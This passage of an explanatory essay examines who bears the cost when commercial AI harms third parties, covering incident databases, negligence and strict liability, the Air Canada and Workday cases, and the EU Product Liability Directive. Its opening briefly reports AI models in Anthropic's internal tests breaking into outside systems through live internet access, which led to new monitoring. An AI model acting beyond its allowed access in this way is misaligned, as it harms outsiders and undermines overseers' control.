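No buyer was involved in these tests, so none could have demanded better. The tests also complicate the idea of restraint, because longer testing normally protects the public, but here the testing caused the trouble. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked.

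Outsiders could hardly have uncovered these incidents, because only the developer has transcripts of its models' work. Victims therefore often depend on the company that harmed them to tell them about it. To look for more break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged.

### What incident databases can show

Two public databases might show how often each group is harmed. The AI Incident Database names the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties for each case. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in that database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The OECD runs a separate monitor based on news reports, and AI writes the text of its entries.

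Neither database provides reliable totals for the buyers, users and third parties harmed. Sorting the victims in every entry by hand would mostly show which harms reach the press. For example, if 1,000 businesses lost data to faulty agents and AI systems defamed 100 people, data losses would be ten times as common as defamations. But if 1% of the data losses and 20% of the defamations made the news, a database would contain ten data losses and 20 defamations.

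Incident databases can also miss harm to third parties. Businesses keep failures quiet to avoid embarrassment, but people who never learn that an algorithm rejected them can't tell a journalist about it either. Lawsuits, famous victims and harms in English-speaking countries attract attention. Yearly growth in reported incidents may also reflect wider use of AI or closer reporting, so it doesn't show that any particular system became more dangerous. The databases are good evidence that commercial AI harms third parties, but very weak evidence of how often this happens.

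### What liability returns to the developer

A victim who sues for negligence must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a loss the law recognises. Under product liability, the victim often needs to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

Courts have not resolved whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Setzer's mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over the design of its app. She had also sued Google, and both companies agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

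OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in the same month as the Florida ruling. A journalist had received a claim from ChatGPT that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement, but soon realised that it was false and never published it. The judge found that OpenAI had warned users about errors, that Walters had not shown negligence, and that he had suffered no damage. Wolf River's claim is stronger on damage, since customers believed Google's output and cancelled contracts.

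Whether developers face negligence or strict liability directly affects their launch decisions. Suppose an agent earns its developer $1 per task but causes outsiders an average of $2 of harm per task, even though the developer has taken every reasonable precaution. A developer liable only for negligence would pay nothing and keep selling the agent. Under strict liability, it would lose an average of $1 per task, so it would withdraw the agent or wait for a safer version.

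Negligence law can still discourage racing. In their suit, the Raines attribute the week-long safety test of GPT-4o to OpenAI's rush to beat Google. If a jury accepted that and found that longer testing would have prevented the death, OpenAI would have to pay damages for rushing. Companies often defend themselves by showing that they did what their competitors did, but that is weaker evidence of care if every competitor is rushing. Courts can also find a whole industry careless. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, even though few tugboats had them.

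Proving cause is often the hardest part of a claim. A chatbot's user may have been ill for years, and a client may have cancelled a contract for several reasons. Suppose a fifth of the people harmed by an AI system discover what caused their loss, half of those sue, and half of the suits succeed. The developer then pays for 5% of the harm (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), even if every winner recovers the full amount. In the earlier example of a month's delay, the developer waited only if it had to pay for at least 60% of the harm.

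Courts could in theory make up the difference by awarding each successful plaintiff 20 times the loss, but the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the actual harm will rarely be constitutional.

A developer's limited assets also weaken its incentive to prevent harm, even if it is very valuable. Reported plans for Anthropic's share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. If it caused a $15 trillion catastrophe, its owners could lose that $1.5 trillion, a tenth of the total cost. They would therefore have reason to treat the catastrophe as if it were a tenth as bad.

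### Who pays when a buyer deployed the system

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this a remarkable submission. In February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

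The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it illustrates a common result. The customer dealt with the airline, so the airline paid. The chatbot's developer would pay only if the airline could recover the money under their contract, and standard contracts shift little of the loss to the developer. The award gave Air Canada only a weak reason to buy a better chatbot. If one conversation in 1,000 led to a similar award, the airline's average cost would be about 81 Canadian cents per conversation. Most disappointed customers also wouldn't sue over a few hundred dollars.

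The company that supplied the software can sometimes be sued too. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software. He sued Workday for discrimination, although its customers were the employers. In 2024 a federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it allowed Mobley to seek out other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. If this approach succeeds, third parties could hold a vendor liable even when its customers are satisfied.

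Workday, the vendor in that case, still isn't a frontier developer. If it had built its tool on another company's model, Mobley would have had to trace the problem past Workday to that company, and each company involved could have argued that another had caused it.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive addresses several of these obstacles. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member countries must update their laws by that date. A model launched before then generally stays under the older rules unless the developer later modifies it substantially.

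The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. An injured person can claim even if someone else bought the product. If a defective model causes the fault in a finished product, the victim can claim against both the company that built the product and the model's developer, as the maker of a component. Neither company can use a contract to escape liability to the victim.

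Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect, its causal link to the harm, or both, provided the victim shows that they are likely. The company then has to disprove the presumption. This could help Europeans in the position of the Raines, because the directive covers death and medically recognised psychological harm.

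It leaves out many of the other victims described here. Only individuals can claim, so it would not help Wolf River or the Munich publishers, and it doesn't cover damage to reputation. It covers lost data only if the owner did not use it for professional purposes, which excludes PocketOS. It doesn't pay for discrimination either, so a rejected job applicant would need to sue under another law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

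### Civilians and commercial third parties compared

| Question | Civilians in a foreign war | Third parties harmed by commercial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can they sue? | Rarely, and usually not over combat | Usually, but they must prove cause and a loss the law recognises |
| Can they vote against those responsible? | Usually not | Often, if the company operates under their own government |
| Can they boycott? | No | Only if they are also customers |
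| Can anyone identify them? | Often, if investigators can reach the place | Sometimes they don't know themselves |
| How bad is the typical harm? | Death, injury or a lost home | Lost money, reputation or privacy, and occasionally death |

Weapons and commercial AI are most alike in that the people who choose the systems mainly notice failures that hurt their own side. A commander sees a drone miss its target, and an employer sees hiring software crash. But the commander doesn't automatically find out when a drone hits a family's house by mistake, and the employer doesn't automatically find out when the software rejects a good applicant. In both fields, demand for reliability is therefore weakest where failures harm outsiders, and pressure to protect them has to come from law, politics or conscience.

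Weapons and commercial AI differ most in who makes the rules. A state that bombs a foreign village decides whether its own law lets the villagers claim compensation, and can usually refuse to appear before an international court. A company has to obey courts and legislatures that it doesn't control, though it can lobby them. This makes it much easier to hold companies responsible for the harm they cause than to make states liable for harm in war through war torts. Governments blocked Grok within weeks of the first reports, while victims' families waited eight years for a settlement over Flight 655.

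Harm to civilians in war may be easier to detect than harm from commercial AI. Bodies and ruins show that people were harmed, and journalists or aid workers can often find out where a missile came from. The Pentagon made no site visits to assess its three strikes in Yemen, but other people could count the dead. An applicant rejected by software has no comparable evidence that anything went wrong.

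The analogy with weapons also makes commercial AI sound more violent than it usually is. A false search summary can ruin a small company, but most errors waste an hour or cost a few hundred dollars. Many people harmed by AI also use it, and some can switch to another provider. But one person's boycott has little effect, and Wolf River could not have protected itself by using a different search engine, because its customers were reading Google's summaries.

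Harms can also go uncompensated when each victim loses too little to justify suing. If a faulty system costs a million people $50 each, the total loss is $50 million, but no sensible person would hire a lawyer to recover $50. Class actions, in which one case covers many victims, partly solve this problem, but customers may have given up the right to join one. OpenAI's consumer terms, for instance, require most disputes with American users to go to individual arbitration. Third parties have not agreed to such terms, or to the limits on damages in developers' contracts with businesses, so they may be able to recover more than a customer could if they can find out who harmed them and prove it.
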